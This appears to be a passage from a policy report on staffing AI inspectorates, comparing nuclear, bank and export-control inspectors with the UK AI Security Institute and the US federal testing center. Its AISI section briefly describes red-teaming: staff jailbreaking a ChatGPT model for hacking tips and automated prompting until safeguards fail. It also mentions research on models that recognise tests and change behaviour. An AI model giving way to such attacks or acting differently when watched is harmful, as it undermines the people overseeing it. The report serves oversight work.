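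It's hard to say how much the better pay helps, because nobody has shown how many staff would have left on ordinary pay. In 2023 the NRC lost 7.4% of its staff, within the government's usual range of 7% to 9%, and its auditors judged that it was good at keeping people. The FDIC's attrition had generally been lower than the government's, though the gap was closing by 2022. These figures suggest that better pay keeps established staff from leaving in large numbers, though it clearly hasn't been enough to keep the FDIC's trainees.

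An exemption from the usual hiring rules also does little if an agency doesn't use it. The NRC's exemption covers recruitment as well as pay, yet the agency ranked 23rd out of 24 mid-sized agencies for hiring speed. Its auditors blamed a cumbersome process and a shortage of support staff, and recommended that the NRC plan to use its exemption more widely.

### Familiarity and the revolving door

An inspector who inspects the same company for years may come to like its staff, accept their explanations too readily or hesitate to cause trouble for them. She may also be lenient with a company that might offer her a job. People call the movement of staff between regulators and industry the revolving door.

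Rotation is meant to limit familiarity. The NRC also has managers observe inspectors at work, and it sends resident inspectors to inspect other plants so that they don't judge everything by their own. Federal law bars a bank examiner from taking a paid job at a bank for a year after she leaves government if she had lead responsibility for that bank for at least two months of her final year. The rule doesn't stop junior examiners from joining the bank or senior examiners from going straight to one of its competitors.

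Federal employees also can't work on a matter that affects their own investments. The NRC and the bank regulators go further and forbid many of their staff to own shares in companies the agencies oversee. However, the NRC's job notice for trainee inspectors describes the post as not subject to reporting under the agency's share-ownership restrictions.

There is little direct evidence that long postings make nuclear inspectors lenient. When NRC staff recommended the ten-year limit, they concluded that existing safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) criticised the agency for issuing inconsistent rules on tour length, which could damage public confidence, but didn't show that longer tours had led to worse inspections. None of the other agencies in the NRC's comparison worried about objectivity, but this is weak evidence, since an agency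 that doesn't look for bias is unlikely to find it. The NRC's own measure of objectivity tracks whether residents gain varied experience, not whether their decisions are lenient, which is much harder to count.

Research on banks gives some reason to doubt that the revolving door corrupts examiners. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied banks that federal and state examiners inspected in turn. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners' leniency was associated with more bank failures, but the researchers found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Differences in resources and in concern for the local economy fitted the evidence better.

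Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced examiners' careers and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, more examiners would probably leave when enforcement was lax. They suggest that strict and complicated regulation makes people who understand it more valuable to banks.

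*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners, by contrast, granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other prospective employers. The effect was strongest when those firms were hiring. AI inspectors may resemble patent examiners more than bank inspectors, because judging whether a model is dangerous leaves a lot of room for discretion and there are few possible employers. A second inspector with no prospect of a job at the company could review the most important judgments.

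The evidence of harm from vacant posts is currently stronger than the evidence of harm from long tours. A short tour limit that leaves a post vacant could therefore weaken oversight more than letting an inspector stay a few years too long.

### Inspectors stationed at an AI developer

Resident inspectors at an AI developer could do much the same daily work as those at a nuclear plant. They could attend meetings about large training runs and model releases, read job logs and incident reports, and talk to staff who had concerns. They would need a legal right to search the company's systems themselves, because otherwise they would see only what the company chose to show them.

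Suppose a government wanted six qualified inspectors at each of ten developers. If it lost trainees at the FDIC's rate of 15.4% a year, it would have to recruit about 100 people to have 60 left after three years. Training those 60 at $400,000 each would cost $24 million, or $2.4 million per developer. Companies that can afford frontier training runs could easily pay that in fees. A fixed annual levy would work better than hourly bills, since a company couldn't reduce it by arguing for fewer inspections.

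AI changes a lot in three years, so the NRC's task-by-task method would suit AI inspection better than one long course. Recruits could start checking compute accounts once a mentor had approved their work, and learn to judge experiments later. When methods changed, they would need to requalify only in the affected tasks. The first mentors would need recent experience training large models.

Rotating resident inspectors would be harder at AI developers than at nuclear plants. A resident who moved from one frontier developer to another would know the first company's secrets and would need to learn a new set of internal tools. It would be better to let residents stay for several years, stagger their terms so that someone always knew the company well, and send visiting inspectors to check their conclusions. The visitors would need strict limits on what they could read.

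A one-year ban on joining the inspected company would also do less than it does in banking, because an inspector could take her knowledge to a rival. A ban on joining any frontier developer would prevent this, but the government would probably have to pay her salary while it lasted. If 60 inspectors stayed four years on average, about 15 would leave each year, and paying them would add roughly a quarter to the salary bill.

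A ban on holding shares in frontier developers would need a transition period, because recruits may be unable to sell shares from a previous job quickly. Until they sell, the inspectorate could keep them away from decisions that affect the value of those shares. Assigning them to inspect a rival company wouldn't remove the conflict, since bad news for one developer may be good for another.

A 15% retention payment may be enough to keep a nuclear engineer, but it would do little to keep someone whom an AI company has offered several times her salary.

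## Export officers who check where AI chips end up

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls US exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, already sends officials abroad to check where AI chips have gone. These visits, called end-use checks, are the closest thing the United States has to datacenter inspections abroad. The officials are criminal investigators, so BIS doesn't have to outbid AI companies to hire them.

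### How an end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* describes two kinds of check. Before BIS decides on an export licence, an officer may visit the foreign buyer to see whether the business is genuine. After a shipment, an officer may visit to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them lawfully.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) sets out the steps in a check. Suppose an American company has sold 500 AI servers to a datacenter in Malaysia. A BIS specialist flags the sale while searching shipping, licensing and intelligence records for risky exports. Once her supervisor approves the check, she asks the exporter for the licence, shipping papers, invoice and perhaps photographs of the product. She notifies the Malaysian government,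 the buyer or both, and an officer arranges the visit through the US embassy.

The officer depends on their cooperation to get in. The notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

At the datacenter, the officer compares the equipment with the paperwork. An invoice may show only that the buyer paid for 500 servers of a certain model. The officer needs serial numbers to tell those 500 from any others, but the audit's examples of documents that specialists request don't include them. Exporters of AI chips could file the numbers with BIS at the time of sale, so the officer wouldn't have to rely on a list from the buyer.

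The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision. The last column gives the results of 676 checks on goods that might have reached Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Meaning | What should follow | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the rules allow | Nothing | 544 |
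| Unfavourable | There are signs of misuse or diversion | Extra screening of future licence applications; a possible investigation | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer couldn't complete the check | Extra screening; possible addition to a public list of unverified companies | 94 |

These checks clearly find some problems. Almost 20% had a bad result, which BIS cites as evidence that the checks work. But that figure doesn't show how many of the 544 favourable ratings went to buyers who had fooled the officer, and the most common bad result was that the check was inconclusive.

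### Weak work at the desk

Eight specialists chose the Russia and Belarus checks from millions of shipping records, mostly with manual searches and spreadsheets. One specialist looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and none had carried out a risk assessment. The auditors examined 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's main system. Nobody could find even the trip reports for seven of them.

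BIS didn't always act on the results either. It failed to put 15 of the 94 unverified cases on its internal watch list, and took 706 days to add one of the others. A 2020 audit had already found that specialists used different methods to choose checks. More officers abroad would help less if staff in Washington kept sending them to the wrong places and failing to act on their reports.

BIS agreed to write down its procedures and train its specialists in them. It refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that an arbitrary target would make officers rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets in its annual performance plan. Their argument is stronger, because BIS could base the number on the size of diversion it wants to catch, as Shavit did for training runs.

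### How many officers, and how many checks

The number of officers has grown quickly from a very low base. The table combines figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its auditors, Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and the July 2026 testimony of the bureau's head, Kessler, in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

| Date | Officers abroad | Details |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 7 | Covered 43 countries, about six each |
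| Fiscal years 2022 and 2023 | 11 | Plus one analyst, in ten locations |
| June 2025 | 12 | BIS wanted 30 |
| July 2026 | 25 | BIS wanted 65 |

BIS recorded 2,988 checks of all kinds in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about 1,500 a year. The 11 officers did most of them, with help from two agents who travelled from the United States. If those 13 people had done all the checks, each would have done about 115 a year, or roughly one every two working days. At that pace an officer can confirm that a machine tool is in the right factory, but a three-day inspection of a datacenter would replace one or two other checks.

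The auditors calculate that officers check less than 1% of the items the country exports each year. BIS objects that most exports, such as farm produce, are outside its authority or pose little risk. Neither the audit nor Kessler's testimony gives a separate figure for AI chips.

Coverage of AI chips could be much higher than 1%, because buyers install them in large groups. Suppose foreign buyers receive a million controlled AI chips a year in shipments of 1,000. If a tenth of BIS's checks went to these shipments, officers could visit about 15% of the shipments once. But a visit shows only where the chips were that day, and a buyer could resell them the following week.

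Repeated visits would need more people. If 250 of the 500 datacenters in the earlier worked example were outside the United States, visiting each once a year would take 3,000 inspector-days, again assuming teams of four who stay three days. That is 120 days a year for each of 25 officers, more than the roughly 100 days that nuclear inspectors travel. With 65 officers it would be about 46 days each, which looks possible, though they would still have to check every other controlled product.

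### Investigators on short postings

The officers are BIS special agents attached to American embassies and consulates. The Commerce Department's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job* (2026) offered $102,409 to $150,391 a year, plus a quarter of base pay for being available at irregular hours and a home or housing allowance abroad. Applicants had to already be federal employees, with at least a year of fairly senior experience related to export control law. They also needed a Top Secret clearance, had to complete the federal course for criminal investigators or an equivalent, and had to stay proficient with firearms.

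The notice didn't require a degree or any knowledge of computer hardware. Qualifying experience included export investigations, work with foreign officials and planning trade seminars. Officers also advise foreign governments on their export laws and support trade fairs. Experience in these areas helps an officer question a buyer or spot a shell company, but it is less useful for telling a working AI server from a convincing copy. BIS could therefore send a datacenter technician on the most important visits.

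A posting initially lasts two years and can be extended to five. Officers then have a right to return to their old agency, which should make a temporary job abroad more attractive. But two years is short compared with the seven the NRC long allowed its inspectors to stay at one plant, and it gives an officer little time to learn which local companies are genuine.

### New money and slow hiring

BIS's enforcement arm received $87 million in fiscal year 2025 (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*), and the administration requested a 123% increase for 2026. The resulting bill gave the whole bureau $235 million and set no deadline for spending $94 million of it (Congressional Record, 2026, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development*). Enforcement's share was $122 million, about 40% more than the year before.

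The president signed the bill on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 27 May, BIS was still advertising for officers in Paris, Panama City, Riyadh, Johannesburg and Seoul. If hiring took the federal average of 101 days, a successful applicant would have started in early September. Kessler's figure of 25 therefore probably includes some posts that were empty when he gave it.

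Recruitment was a constraint as well as money. Applicants need experience of export controls, so many of the most likely candidates already work for BIS, and each one who goes abroad leaves a post to fill at home. BIS could fill foreign posts faster by accepting customs investigators from other agencies and teaching them export law.

For fiscal year 2027, Kessler asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget to $301 million and the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669. He also wanted 38 more engineers and technical experts on the licensing side to support investigations. In Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That may be true of agents who build cases against large American companies. But fines are a poor way to judge an officer abroad, who brings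 in no money by confirming that a datacenter has all its chips.

The workload is growing too. In January 2026 the administration began to consider licences for some advanced chips case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out that more licensed trade means more licence conditions to monitor.

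### The replica servers

The alleged replica servers and sham legal assistant in the Super Micro case show how much an officer might miss. Kessler describes a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia, apparently the same case.

An officer who compared the replicas' serial-number stickers with an invoice would have found that they matched. He could have discovered the fraud by asking the staff to turn on machines he chose at random. If a fifth of the servers were replicas, a test of 20 would include at least one about 99% of the time. A hall of dead servers would also be quiet and cool and use very little electricity, although the company could claim that it was still installing them. The officer could have checked the supposed legal assistant's identity with one telephone call to the law firm.

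But even a perfect inspection would not have revealed where the real servers were or who had paid for them. That evidence would be in bank transfers, messages and shipping records, often spread over several countries. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports a larger BIS budget, says smugglers often use shell companies and intermediaries in places where enforcement is weak. To find them, BIS needs people with a background in criminal investigation as well as technicians.

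### Chips that report their own location

Chips that reported their location would have made the replica scheme much harder. The copies couldn't have answered a cryptographic challenge, and the genuine chips would either have replied from the wrong region or not replied at all.

Timing a chip's reply, as described earlier, gives only a rough location. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. That rules out mainland China, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, let alone which building it is in.

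The main change for officers would be how they choose where to go. A specialist could start with chips that had stopped reporting, which should be a better guide than a spreadsheet of old shipments. Suppose a million chips abroad report regularly, and 0.45% break and need replacing each year, as at the American supercomputing center mentioned earlier. Then 4,500 chips would stop reporting each year. If repair records accounted for nine in ten and each of the others required a separate visit, there would be 450 visits, enough work for about four officers at BIS's pace. A firewall that blocked reports from a whole datacenter would add thousands of chips to the list at once, but a single visit could cover them all.

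Location reports couldn't replace the visits BIS makes before granting a licence, because those visits check the buyer and take place before any chips arrive. The reports also wouldn't cover older chips that can't send their location.

Location reporting faces serious objections besides MIRI's warning about stolen keys. Armed forces and companies may not want a foreign government to know where their computers are. Buyers may also choose a different supplier if they suspect that the US government could switch off a chip that can report to it. A system that reported only a chip's country, to a party both sides trusted, would partly address the privacy objection.

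### What the officers cannot see

End-use checks can confirm that chips are present, but not what they compute. This limit matters more since November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is part of an American-headquartered company that meets certain reporting requirements. This part of the rule suits the officers' existing work, because they can visit those countries and look for the chips.

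The rule also restricts exports to foreign datacenters that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Every chip may be at the licensed location while a customer in Shanghai uses it over the internet, so the officer would need to see contracts and billing records and then find out who owns the customer. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* explains that many Chinese technology companies have several layers of holding companies, which makes ownership hard to verify.

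Even knowing the customer's real name may not be enough to tell whether the restriction applies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. To enforce that exemption, someone has to determine whether a Chinese customer is using its chips to rank products or to train a frontier model, and BIS doesn't require its officers to have the skills to do that.

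## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

People who can tell whether a customer is ranking products or training a frontier model have usually worked on frontier models. The British government has hired more than a hundred technical specialists, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for its AI Security Institute (AISI), a London-based body that studies and tests advanced AI. AISI has added technical staff faster than the IAEA hires inspectors, but it tests only the models that companies choose to share and has no power to inspect anyone.

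### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chair that June, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to join. The UK government published Hogarth's first progress report in September, after 11 weeks of work. By then the researchers had over 50 years of combined frontier AI experience. Later that autumn, Hogarth wrote in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the research team had tripled and its combined experience had reached 150 years.

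A team's combined years of experience is an imprecise measure, since 50 years could mean five people with ten years each or 25 people with two. But it gives some indication of skill, unlike a count of staff.

In November 2023 the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

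| Date | Number | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in the department |
| February 2024 | 23 | Researchers who had joined since October |
| February 2024 | about 200 | Officials at the institute and in the AI policy directorate |
| May 2024 | over 30 | The institute's technical team |
| May 2026 | roughly 100 | "Employees", in a newspaper report |
| October 2026 | over 100 | Technical experts |

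The 2024 researcher counts come from the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* and *Fourth progress report*. The much larger figure of 200 comes from a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and includes people who worked on regulation, strategy and international policy.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, puts the AI Security Institute's staff at roughly 100, but that figure probably covers only technical staff. The institute's *About* page lists "100+ technical staff" and, separately, teams for policy, operations and strategy. In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan, the minister for AI, also mentions over a hundred technical experts.

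Based on these figures, the technical team grew by about 70 people in the 29 months to October 2026, a net gain of about 29 a year. The IAEA hires 15 to 25 inspectors a year, a figure that doesn't subtract departures.

Funding helped the institute. The taskforce started with £100 million, and in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if the institute still needed it. AISI now receives £66 million a year, about nine times the budget of its US counterpart. It also has priority access to public supercomputers, part of a programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

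### Hiring outside the usual rules

The British civil service must normally fill posts through fair and open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that this rule made it difficult to hire people whom AI companies were also pursuing. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, such candidates expect to start work within a week of applying. The NRC, by comparison, took an average of 148 days to hire someone.

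The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. For AISI it piloted "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for a defined type of role, as long as it put them through technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how the institute used the approvals and raised the number of exemptions as the institute's processes and reporting improved. Other organisations have since received similar approvals. The Commission publishes the exemptions it approves for more senior posts.

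Candidates expect hiring to take one week, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) may well take longer. Its *Careers* page describes a CV and short statement, one or two skills tests, and two to four interviews. Even so, class approvals look like a good model for an AI inspectorate, because they shorten the formalities and keep the technical tests. The published list of exemptions also matters, because an inspectorate that hired without open competition would have to show that it wasn't giving jobs to friends of the companies.

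Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that obstacles remain. Rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. Name-blind recruitment and standardised interview panels, though meant to make hiring fairer, can make it harder to recognise rare technical skills.

Security vetting may be the hardest obstacle to remove. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Xander Davies, who heads one of its red teams, is American. But the two middle levels of vetting, the counter-terrorist check and security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten or more. Wallich says that experts who haven't lived in the country long enough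 can't share what they know in classified settings.

A foreign engineer who came for two years might become eligible for clearance only when she was about to leave. This would be a bigger problem for an inspectorate, which would want to compare a developer's records with secret intelligence about chip purchases or hidden datacenters. The inspectorate could give that work to a small cleared team and let other staff audit code and logs without seeing the intelligence.

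### What the institute pays

Civil service pay scales are far too low for machine-learning researchers, so AISI adds a technical allowance to the base salary. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, gives these rates:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 |
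| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At level 7, the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the salary. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, which excludes the allowance. The contribution at level 7 is about £21,600 a year, and would be about £42,000 if the allowance counted.

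The top rate of £145,000 is about $195,000, about 50% more than the best-paid international inspectors earn. But senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers earn roughly 2.6 to 15 times as much, based on figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some of them call a tour of duty.

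AISI could probably afford to pay more. A hundred specialists at the top rate would cost about £16.7 million a year including pensions, a quarter of its budget. Doubling their salaries would add £14.5 million, but at about $390,000 each they would still earn less than the $500,000 at the bottom of the industry range. A government that wants to hire such specialists therefore has to offer something besides money.

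Hogarth recognised this early. In Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, the taskforce says that its hardest challenge is persuading leading researchers to join, and that prestige and the chance to learn, as well as pay, attract them to AI companies. To attract them, AISI's advertisement offers access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and direct influence on government.

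AISI has shown that a government can recruit good AI researchers for less than half of what industry pays. It is harder to say whether the same people would accept a job as an auditor. An inspectorate's staff would see companies' secrets, could publish very little, and would spend much of their time checking logs against a rule. The inspectorate might need to let them spend part of each year on research.

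### How long people stay

The careers of people who have left suggest that short stays are common, at least among those who led the institute or helped set it up.

AISI has changed its leadership twice in about three years. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to a senior AI post in the same department in 2025. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

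The technical leaders have changed too. Jade Leung became chief technology officer in early 2024 and gave up the full-time role in September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she remains as vice-chair and is taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The institute's careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Wallich now works for an American nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is founding an AI company in San Francisco, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

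These few people are the most visible departures, so they can't be used to estimate a reliable departure rate. If 100 specialists stayed for two and a half years on average, the institute would have to hire 40 a year to stay the same size. It can sustain that turnover because its recruits arrive able to do the work. An inspectorate that spent two years qualifying each recruit, as the NRC does, would get only six months of fully qualified work from a tour of that length. Tours of duty therefore suit experts who evaluate models or advise on audits much better than people who have to learn an inspector's whole job.

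### The Mythos test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The testing was meant to find vulnerabilities before anyone deployed such systems in critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). AISI released its findings six days after the announcement. Its main warning, as summarised by CEPA, was that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

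One of AISI's tests that spring was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The Star reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

The attack is a demanding test because it has 32 steps. A model that had to get every step right at the first attempt, and succeeded at each one 95% of the time, would finish the attack in only about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). To finish half the time, it would need to succeed at nearly 98% of the steps. A real attacker can retry, so the required success rate is lower, but the model still has to notice its mistakes and recover from them. Short questions about hacking would be a much weaker test of that ability.

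The work probably took more than six days. AISI had early access, so it may have begun testing before the announcement, and its staff must have spent far longer designing the tests. An inspectorate that hired evaluators only after a dangerous model appeared couldn't have worked this quickly.

The institute also looks for weaknesses that companies can fix. Davies's team once broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking tips from it. In other cases the team uses its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards fail. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. These results are strong evidence that government employees can find problems that a company's own staff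 have missed.

The tests soon become too easy, though. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the length nearly triples in a year, so evaluators have to keep building harder tests. Much of their work is therefore research, which is one reason researchers want to join evaluation teams.

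### Access without legal power

AISI depends on companies' permission to do any of this. Its founding paper states that it is "not a regulator", doesn't certify models as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release them. By May 2024, a committee of MPs had expressed "major concern" that the institute couldn't access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported.

The arrangement nearly broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request was justified on the grounds that the companies are American. Access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that the institute can no longer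 take its privileged access for granted, and point out that only legislation could give it the power to compel companies.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it couldn't send inspectors into a datacenter in Texas, and the US government could still tell a company not to cooperate. British inspectors would have a much stronger position at Google DeepMind's London offices and at datacenters in the UK.

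Sources also disagree about how much AISI learns about how companies build models. The Star says AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be partly true if companies discuss their safeguards and safety plans with AISI but withhold their training data, code and compute accounts. Either way, AISI can't demand a document or check whether a company has left something out. Much of its testing resembles the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance.

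### Could it become an inspectorate?

Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Before then, Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but the state had nobody to enforce them. Britain has the opposite problem with AI, because the government has the experts but hardly any law for them to enforce.

Ministers have been cautious about changing that. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would receive binding regulatory functions. The reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not commit to this and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. A year later the government sounded more willing. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promises support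 for AI verification, meaning checks on companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. It also says the government will look at how companies could report serious incidents and near misses.

If Parliament did create inspection powers, AISI's staff could already do model evaluation, one of the three jobs of AI inspection. They also study whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour, which anyone relying on test results needs to know. Staff who have trained large models at AI companies could fairly quickly learn to audit training runs, because they know what a normal run looks like and what an engineer should be able to explain about it. Specialists in cyberattacks could help detect doctored logs.

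Facility inspection would be almost entirely new to AISI, since none of its listed research areas involves counting chips or tracing network cables. It would have to hire datacenter technicians, investigators who know how to preserve evidence, and lawyers who can defend a finding in court. The technicians could practise on the public supercomputers to which AISI already has priority access, and auditors could learn there to compare job logs with chip-hours. One team of four could visit ten large datacenters each quarter, as in the earlier example.

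The number of experts would be a tighter limit. Supplying the 60 resident inspectors in the earlier example would take more than half of AISI's technical staff, and model testing would suffer badly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn more generally against overstretching these staff. They want AISI to work on verification research and help set requirements for private assurance firms, which the national accreditation service could then certify.

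Inspection powers could also damage what AISI does well. Companies now share unreleased models with AISI staff, who help to fix them. If those staff could impose fines, a company's lawyers would probably want to approve every conversation. But an institute that relies on goodwill may hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a company whose next model it wants to test.

A separate inspectorate that could call on AISI's experts seems the better arrangement. Inspectors would hold the legal powers and do the routine checks, while AISI would write the tests, train the auditors and give an opinion on difficult cases. The IAEA's inspectors similarly rely on outside laboratories. The law would have to let the inspectorate pass confidential evidence to AISI, and both AISI's staff and the companies would need to know in advance when AISI was acting for the inspectorate.

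AISI has some experience teaching people outside its field. Wallich and a colleague developed a course on the capabilities of frontier AI that reached more than 400 civil servants. The course teaches the basics and wouldn't qualify anyone to audit a training run. But a similar course would be useful for the customs officers, accountants and police investigators an inspectorate might recruit, who would at least learn when to call an expert.

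### Shares and jobs at AI companies

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after joining the government, a decision he called "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A $1 million stake at the first valuation would be worth $225 million at the second, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

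Few recruits who own shares in AI companies would willingly make such a sacrifice. AISI's job advertisement sets out vetting and nationality rules but mentions no limit on shareholdings, though the general code of conduct for civil servants applies. For a research body that makes no binding decisions, it may be enough to require disclosure and keep staff off work that involves their former employers. An inspectorate would need a firm rule on shareholdings and would lose some good candidates because of it.

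More recently, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Matt Clifford's new lobbying role at Anthropic (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford used to advise the prime minister on AI and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah asked what stops him from passing on commercially valuable information and whether some conflicts of interest are too serious to manage by sitting out particular decisions. AISI wasn't involved, but its staff will face similar job offers, and they know about weaknesses in several companies' unreleased models.

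Secondments raise the same problem in a milder form. Some companies were interested in lending staff to AISI, according to its founding paper. In 2025 the British and American governments agreed to exchange staff between their institutes. Staff on loan from another government have fewer commercial conflicts of interest than staff on loan from a developer.

### Institutes in other countries

Many countries have copied Britain's institute. In 2024, the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia, South Korea, France and Kenya were among the founding members of an international network of AI institutes. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and the country opened its AI security center in 2026.

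Britain received the Mythos model and none of the others outside the United States did, which gives a rough measure of how far ahead Britain is. Bradley attributes Britain's close partnership with the US government to its membership in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Canada and Australia are also members, so that can't be the whole explanation. AISI's early start, funding and technical staff probably explain much of the difference.

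The smaller institutes don't have to build everything themselves, because AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for free. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes already use it. Staff who know the same software could more easily repeat one another's tests or work in a joint team. CEPA warns that institutes may instead develop competing standards, which would require companies to put the same model through several different evaluations.

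A country that is unlikely to get early access to frontier models could concentrate on inspecting its own datacenters. Singapore, for instance, is one of the places where American officers now have to look for exported chips. It could train technicians to count those chips without first hiring a hundred AI researchers.

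## The United States: a small federal testing center and laws that rely on private auditors

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government has far more to audit and test than Singapore does, and more legal power over the companies. But its main testing center for AI models receives only $10 million a year from Congress, can't compel a company to cooperate and has had no permanent director since July 2026. Illinois has passed a law that relies on private auditors, and some members of Congress want a national system of the same kind.

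### One center, three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus more on national security and foreign models.

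By the end of September 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A House bill would give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

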